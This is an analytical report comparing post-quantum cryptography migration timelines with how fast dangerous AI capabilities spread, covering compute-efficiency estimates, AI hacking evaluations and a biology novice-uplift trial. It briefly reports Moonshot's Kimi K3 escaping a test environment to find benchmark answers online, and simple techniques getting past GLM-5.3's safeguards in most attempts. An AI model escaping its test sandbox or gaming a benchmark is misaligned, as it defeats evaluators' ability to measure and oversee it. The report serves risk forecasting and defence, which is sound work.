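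| UK organisations | Plan by 2028, most urgent changes by 2031, complete by 2035 |
| EU member states | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, medium-risk uses by the end of 2035 |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |

Reports differ on the deadline for the remaining US federal systems. Otto writes that the June order moved the overall deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026) write in *Feds* that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, and that the earlier dates apply only to high-value and high-impact systems. Their account fits better with the other descriptions of the order.

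The 2035 date goes back at least to a 2022 presidential memorandum, which asked agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by then. The date therefore has more to do with how fast a large government can move than with any forecast of when a machine will arrive. Gidney does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports NIST's two dates because he does not want security to depend on slow progress. In the inequality, he would plan for a *z* well below the most likely value.

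Even so, 2035 looks late for long-lived secrets. A message sent under the old encryption in 2034 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no machine arrives before 2044. Gershteyn and Alber's forecast, which concerns elliptic-curve encryption, is among the later ones, but it still implies a chance of over 40% that a machine will exist by then. On Grover and colleagues' forecast, which gives even odds between 2029 and 2032, the machine would probably arrive before the 2035 deadline.

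### What changed in December 2026

On 2 December the NSA advised the owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration. AI companies had told the government about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, which the agency treated as a threat in addition to the quantum one. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the discoveries. The NSA's press release sets no new completion date.

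Starting immediately means starting with an inventory of the cryptography an organisation uses, which is the first of the NSA's six steps according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). This is a sensible first step because organisations can't replace encryption they don't know they have, but it is also a sign that some operators are far from finishing.

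Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests larger versions of existing methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch. This adds little protection against quantum computers. By Gidney's figures, breaking a 3,072-bit key would take only about 1.5 times as many logical qubits as breaking a 2,048-bit key, and three times as many of the most demanding operations.

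Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced a target of finishing their own migration in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They had previously planned to finish several years from now. As of 6 December, neither company has announced that any part of the work is complete. Both also signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) with six other large technology companies. The statement supports migrating "as soon as possible" but contains no common date.

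Outside reaction was calmer than the new dates might suggest. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) took the companies' announcement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

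The companies' decision suggests that *y* depends partly on priorities. They cut a plan of several years to less than seven months, apparently by deciding that the work mattered more. But both are rich, young software companies that probably have little old equipment, so they are a poor guide to how fast a power company or a ministry could move. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the challenge will be greatest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff.

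### The costs of moving early

Replacements are newer than the systems they replace, and they can fail. HAWK's designers withdrew it after an AI model found a much better attack, and an organisation that had adopted it early would have had to migrate twice. HAWK was only a candidate, so its failure is mainly a reason not to adopt a replacement before NIST has finished reviewing it.

Even a finished standard may not last. In late November Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards at the centre of the US migration. The company found no practical way to break either, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The NSA's guidance leaves both standards in place.

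Migration can also cause faults. Post-quantum keys and signatures are usually larger, and engineers have to change software that many other systems depend on. When Chrome began using post-quantum encryption by default in 2024, some connections failed because servers or network equipment could not handle the longer opening message. Such a fault could do more harm in a hospital or power grid. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most others.

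Engineers can reduce some of these drawbacks. In a hybrid scheme, two computers combine an old method with a new one, and an attacker has to break both. If the new method fails, the data is as safe as it was before. The NSA also wants buyers to choose equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, so that a second migration takes less time than the first.

The case for moving early seems strong for encryption in transit, because delay exposes more data that nobody can protect afterwards, and a hybrid scheme limits the damage if the replacement turns out to be flawed. Signatures that are easy to update are less urgent, since waiting a year for better software exposes nothing sent in the meantime. Signatures fixed in hardware are the hardest case, because the buyer has to choose a method now and may be unable to change it later.

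### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner applies similar reasoning to AI in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep such capabilities away from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model files and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts each of these measures as a way to gain time, but objects to relying on them for longer than a couple of years, because ever smaller computers would be enough and governments would have to watch ever more people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks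 Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes the related point that nuclear weapons controls have been enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) classifies what people can do with the time available. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking its spread as given. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick employees into giving up access to secret files. The company can make staff names and contact details harder to find, so the criminal has fewer people to write to. It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who may open the files, so fewer attempts succeed. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so a successful theft does less damage.

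Mosca's inequality needs some changes here. There is usually no counterpart to *x*, because an attacker can't use next year's model to attack last year's power grid. If a defence takes longer to put in place than the buffer lasts, work has to begin before the first model with the capability exists. For a defence that takes 24 months and a buffer that lasts 9, it has to begin 15 months before. Somebody must then commit money based on a forecast of AI capabilities, which is hard to make.

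Toner describes the current gap between new private models and openly available equivalents as "months or years". Neither Toner nor Bernardi and colleagues estimate how long each defence would take, but a rough division is possible. Defences that a few organisations control can probably fit into months:

- releasing a model in stages, with defenders getting access first
- using the newest models to find and fix flaws in software that updates automatically
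- sharing warnings, training staff and restricting access to sensitive files
- writing and rehearsing plans for recovery from a major attack
- distributing protective equipment that is already in storage.

Defences that require construction, new laws or changes at thousands of separate organisations probably have to begin before the capability becomes practical. These include reworking security at critical infrastructure providers, adding backup systems, developing broadly effective vaccines and antiviral drugs, expanding disease monitoring and making suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

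Past efforts support this division. Bernardi and colleagues mention a US government competition to develop AI tools that find and fix software flaws, launched in anticipation of AI-assisted attacks. It ran for two years to create the tools, not to install them everywhere. The US government allowed itself four and a half years to protect its most important systems with post-quantum cryptography, although the replacement standards already existed. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

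Finishing a defence in time does not guarantee that it works. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, describes a "narrow window" for preparing while threats are still limited. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) said that government preparations for AI-enabled terrorism might be especially important "in the coming months".

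Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers could do so by recognising an approaching capability sooner. A developer could also decide when to release based on the state of the defences. Under the approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model can be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable in another, depending on how well society could absorb the harm. Waiting helps only until a competitor publishes an equivalent model.

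The buffer can also vanish. Toner worries that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide circulation much better at hacking. Nobody can recall those models, so the only useful defences would be the ones already in place.

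## How fast does the compute needed for a given AI capability fall?

The training compute needed for a given level of AI performance probably falls several-fold a year, but estimates range from less than twofold to about 60-fold. The lowest estimates come from experiments with very small models, and the highest from comparisons of recent commercial models. The rate affects how long an adaptation buffer lasts, because it determines when actors with modest budgets can train an equivalent model themselves. Many of them get the capability sooner by downloading a model that a large developer has published.

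### Measuring the fall

In the simplest method, a researcher picks a level of performance, such as a score on a standard test, and records, for each date, the least training compute anyone had used to reach it. A line fitted to those records gives the trend. If the first model to reach the level took 8 units of compute and another took 1 unit two years later, the requirement halved every eight months.

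Good data are scarce, because many developers keep their training compute secret and new models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. With so few models to compare, estimates can be absurd. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 post by the research group Epoch AI, mentions that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month after Grok 4's release, using about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed kept falling at that rate, it would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

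Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. The best-known example is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who used hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months. They looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, one critic argued that this assumption could have made the estimated rate of progress up to nine times too high.

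Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem of tests becoming too easy by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They then assumed that

C = k log(F) + b

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the gain from adding compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average from comparisons of different-sized models that Meta had trained in the same way. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

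The least certain part of this estimate is *k*. Estimating it from two older families of Meta's models gives a four- or fivefold yearly fall in compute, but the newest family gives a 20-fold fall, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. With statistical uncertainty included, their estimates range from no fall to a 50-fold fall per year.

### The estimates compared

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied the simple method to models from 2023 to 2025. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and extrapolated the savings to larger models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI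 Progress* (Gundlach) studied training methods alone, holding data and model size fixed.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, excluding those trained on a stronger model's output | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
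| Scher | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- or 60-fold, depending on the average used | 3 or 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold (1.49 to 1.65) | 18 months |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 18 months |

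By comparison, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 halved every 15 or 16 months after 2012.

These rates imply very different waits for a group with a thousandth of a leading developer's compute. If the requirement falls 1.57-fold a year, the group will need 15 years to match one of today's leading models. It will need between six and seven years at the 2024 rate, three at Epoch AI's, and less than two if the requirement falls 60-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that small, unmonitored computing clusters, and perhaps even a single consumer graphics chip, could eventually train dangerous models.

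Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher separates catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute, from frontier progress, meaning how much the leaders gain from better methods. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's model. Catch-up is the right measure for forecasting when a dangerous capability will spread, while frontier progress is more useful for predicting when it will first appear.

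Scher's figures are also the least stable, with a yearly fall of twofold at one level of performance and 30,000-fold at another. A critic commenting on the post took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and both expected a fall of about 13-fold over the following year. Scher's own forecast was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI calls the evidence in this field "pretty shoddy", which seems fair. A forecaster should probably use the whole range from 2 to 50 rather than just the best guess of tenfold.

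### Do small developers gain less?

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the innovations they tested cut the compute requirement by less than half. For very small models, all the innovations they tested, plus generous allowances for what they could not test, gave a total reduction of less than 100-fold, while the 2024 estimate implied about 22,000-fold.

They attribute most of the gap to improvements whose benefits grow with scale. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets, about 10^22 operations, gives the early Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of data adds a factor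 of 3.7, and the total gain reaches 3,360-fold. A developer limited to 10^16 operations might have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than from better chips.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for the LSTM. Some gains may also shrink with scale. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data gave a 12-fold gain over six years and better model designs only 3.7-fold. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. They also think the newer designs helped mainly by making very large training runs work at all, which experiments on small models cannot show.

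These small-scale experiments used very little compute. One H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, so at full speed it could complete Patel and Han's largest training run, of 10^19 operations, in about three hours. Eight H100s could reach the 2023 compute budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation in 19 days at full speed, or perhaps seven weeks in practice. A university or a well-funded criminal group can rent that much compute, and would get most of the gains up to 2023. Scale is a more serious barrier for newer methods that help only at the much larger compute budgets of today's leading developers.

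### Four ways to need less

Better training methods and data reduce the number of operations needed to train a model, for anyone who knows the methods and has the data. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although the term understates the contribution of data.

Distillation means training a new model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of BERT's abilities for 3% of its training compute. Such estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. Because somebody has to train that model first, distillation cannot make a capability first appear sooner, though it can greatly shorten the time until others have it. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, so their estimate may be too low for judging how fast capabilities spread.

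People can also get more out of a finished model by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study in which single improvements of this general kind, made after pretraining, usually helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, brought a gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Reasoning models take some extra training, but overall this approach reduces the training compute needed and increases the compute used each time the model runs. Adding tools to a downloaded model uses no training compute, so a legal limit on training compute would not cover it.

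Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of each operation but not the number of operations needed. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or rose 1.4-fold a year. They also give an example that combines improvements in hardware and methods. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the result for a tenth of the price. That implies the cost fell about 3.2-fold a year. If chips followed the usual trend, better methods and other savings contributed about 2.2-fold a year.

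### Who gets a capability, and when

In Pilz and colleagues' model, a gain in efficiency both gives more people access to existing capabilities (the access effect) and helps create new ones (the performance effect). If everyone can use the gain, the largest developers keep their lead and usually discover the new capabilities first.

In practice, the leaders may pull further ahead, because their budgets have grown faster than others' and they keep some of their methods secret. But they can lose their lead if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth very little. A dangerous capability can be similar, because once a model is good enough to do the harm, a better model helps the victims only if someone uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think such a defence could work in computer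 security, where defenders might find flaws first, but they expect some fields, such as biotechnology, to favour the attacker.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have recently matched closed models much sooner than a gradual fall in training costs would suggest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a public closed model had first reached the same score as each open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the files in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier average of three.

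A three-month lag is weak evidence of what a small group could train. If the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of only 1.8 in 93 days, and if it falls 60-fold a year, by 2.8. To catch up in that time, Moonshot must have had not much less compute than the leaders, better methods, or help from distillation. The short lag shows that several large companies are close together in capability and that some of them give their models away. When they do, a small group can get the capability on the day of release, without going through the gradual sequence that Pilz and colleagues describe.

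The true lag is probably longer than these figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, can differ from the average over general tests.

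A downloaded model also needs suitable hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far too many for an ordinary home computer. Smaller models reach similar test scores later, sometimes surprisingly soon. In Scher's data, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was the first model to enter one band of test scores. A year later, in July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 reached the same band with 1.2 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. But the critic of Scher's post had "no idea what's going on with that model", and a high score on popular tests is weak evidence that such a small model could match the larger one at a long, difficult task.

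### Is the fall getting faster?

There are signs that AI progress is accelerating. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But in simulations with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves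 out the supporting evidence.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They all now expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

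Earlier estimates of how much AI helps varied widely. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which the average answer was fourfold. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The new report makes it likely that AI is speeding up research at one leading company, but the size of the effect is still uncertain, and the 80% share is a guess.

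METR measured how fast capability grows, which is linked to how fast the compute requirement falls. By Ho and colleagues' figures, leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, about 0.3 from better methods and the rest from more compute. If the yearly gain doubled while compute grew as before, better methods would have to supply about 0.85 units. The compute needed for a fixed capability would then halve in less than two months instead of four or five. This calculation is too sensitive to *k* to serve as a forecast, but it shows that when capability grows twice as fast with no extra growth in compute, the requirement must be falling much more than twice as fast.

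Whether the acceleration can continue depends partly on how much compute research needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. A quarter needed almost none. Among the rest, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers limited to either eight H100 chips or the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, could still have developed about half of the 36. These estimates exclude failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the total compute used for research was higher.

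Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to matter more, because the largest gains appear only at large scale. The history of the Transformer supports both views. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine, whose eight chips had about a hundredth of the capacity of Barnett's eight H100s. But the Transformer's advantage looked modest at small scale, and only much larger training runs revealed the rest. AI systems could produce many more such ideas if they did research faster and more cheaply than people, but they would still need large computers to find out which ideas work at scale.

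Faster research at one company does not immediately lower the compute requirement for everyone else. If Anthropic keeps a better method to itself, only its own models need less compute to train. Others benefit when the method leaks, when someone rediscovers it, or when they train on the resulting model's output. A forecaster who relies on published methods may therefore see no change in the requirement until a much more capable model appears.

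## Does the RSA comparison fit AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons?

The RSA comparison partly fits AI-enabled cyberattacks but barely fits biological weapons. Evaluators can check whether an AI model has broken into a network and add up what the attempt cost, but only once the model exists. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, and building one is probably limited more by skilled people and physical work than by compute.

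Four features of the RSA-2048 problem let researchers estimate decades ahead what resources breaking it would require. AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons have only some of these features.

| | RSA-2048 | AI-enabled cyberattack | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the capability exactly defined? | Yes | Only for a fixed target | No |
| Can others check success? | Yes, by multiplying | Usually | Not safely |
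| Can anyone calculate the cost beforehand? | Yes, for assumed hardware | No, but they can measure it afterwards | No |
| Is computing the scarce resource? | Yes, in the form of quantum hardware | For the first model, but much less for later users | Probably not |

### Cyberattacks: a clear result on a moving target

"Breaking into a company's network" covers thousands of different tasks, and their difficulty depends on the software, how well the staff maintain it and whether anybody is watching for attacks. Defenders can also make a network harder to attack over time, whereas an RSA-2048 number never becomes harder to factor. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each repair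 makes the next attack a little harder, so the resources an attack requires can rise as well as fall.

Evaluators avoid this problem by testing each model against the same target. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and measures how far a model gets in attacking them without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than AISI's first ranges, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in.

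*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute. But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A well-defended company could be a much harder target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

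Evaluators can easily see whether a model passes such a test, but they also need to know how it passed. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin recounts in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Nobody can cheat this way at factoring, because the two primes are the whole answer however they were found.

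### How quickly are models improving at hacking?

AISI rates each task in its main cyber test suite by the time a human expert would need. It then estimates the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

The table shows how quickly time horizons have doubled. The first three rows come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The last two come from Lyptus Research's study of 291 tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

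| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, made in February 2026, for progress since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's data on software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months |

Models would take about 27 months to progress to tasks ten times as long if the doubling time were 8 months, and about 16 months if it were 4.7. Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

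The current rate is hard to measure because the tests have become too easy. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Most of the suite's task lengths are also expert estimates, not measured times.

The results depend heavily on how much computing a model may use during the test. Evaluators limit this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress. An attacker can make up for a weaker model by using more computing on each attempt, much as the RSA designs trade qubits against running time.

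AISI's time-horizon trend, however, tracks the growing length of tasks that models can complete within a fixed token limit, whereas the RSA series tracks the falling resources needed for a fixed task. The closest counterpart to the RSA series is the price of completing the same task with successive models, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives two such comparisons. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later by the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The price fell by a factor of about 2.5 in the first pair and about 45 in the second. These are advertised prices, which also reflect what each company chooses to charge, so they are too unreliable to yield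 a halving time.

### How soon do others get the same ability?

Once the best-funded actor can break RSA, everyone else may have to wait many years to do the same, but for hacking the wait has recently been about half a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise a comparison that Epoch AI published on 16 October 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored 160. Its score fell between those of two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which put it six to seven months behind closed models. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

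| Source | Open-weight models compared | Lag in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows differ partly because Epoch AI counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview, which scores five points higher on Epoch AI's index. By either estimate, the lag in hacking is longer than the three months Raschka found on general tests in December.

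AISI cautioned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag for open-weight models might not hold for the big jump in April 2026. GLM-5.3 has since come close to matching that jump on roughly the usual schedule. GPT-6 Astra, which can solve Zero Energy, was available by October 2026, so if its capabilities spread as quickly, an open-weight model able to do the same would appear by about May 2027. This forecast extrapolates from only a handful of models, but nobody could make even this kind of forecast for quantum computers, because none has been publicly observed to cross the relevant threshold.

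### What Moonshot gained by removing hacking material

A developer can try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model before publishing it. Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and then tested how well the model could exploit real software flaws. According to Constantin, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

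The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3, so most of that improvement must have come from something else, probably better programming and more persistence on long tasks. Moonshot ran the test itself, and the test covers only one kind of hacking skill. Still, the result suggests that forecasters cannot treat hacking as a separate ability with its own inputs, because much of it seems to come with general progress even when a developer tries to leave it out.

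One developer's restraint also has limited effect if others publish similar models. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could download that model and recover about half of what Moonshot had removed.

### Is compute what attackers lack?

Compute is scarce for whoever trains the first model with a new hacking ability, but running the finished model is cheap. Besides the $50 run against Zero Energy, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, which many criminal groups could afford. The flaws were already public, which made the task easier than finding new ones.

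After the first crossing, then, the main barrier is access to the model. Developers of closed models can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts. Developers who release a model's weights lose most of these options. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards were little obstacle in its tests of earlier open-weight models.

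Attackers still need more than a model and money. AISI's earlier cyber ranges begin after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network, and they contain no defenders who could notice the intrusion. The published prices therefore cover only the part of an attack that a model can do in a test, and a complete attack on a real organisation would cost more.

### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

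Making a biological weapon is far harder to define as a task, because the term covers very different agents and degrees of harm. No responsible researcher would make one to find out whether it works, so researchers test harmless substitutes for parts of the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment, a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for skills used in producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

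Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded versus 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. AI users also tended to get further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

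So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The pooled estimate is more informative because it suggests that a very large benefit is unlikely for these novices using these models.

The models used in the trial are now old. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the newest ones became available only in the last weeks of the trial, in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for newer systems. But they also provided a fully equipped laboratory and left out the work of obtaining materials, so the trial was easier than a real project in those respects.

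### Would cheaper compute make a biological weapon cheaper?

Materials, equipment and hands-on skill may keep the requirement high even if AI advice becomes almost free. Suppose that a share *s* of a project's total cost depends on compute, and that this part becomes *k* times cheaper. The new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − s) + s/k

If compute accounts for a tenth of a hypothetical project's cost and becomes a thousand times cheaper, the project still costs about 90% of what it did before. A rapid fall in the price of AI therefore need not bring the crossing date much closer.

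The main reply is that AI may also reduce the skill a person needs. Part of what looks like a labour cost would then depend on compute, and *s* would be larger than it seems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this for work at a computer. Novices with language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often came close to or beat human experts. But on one long written test, AI made no clear difference.

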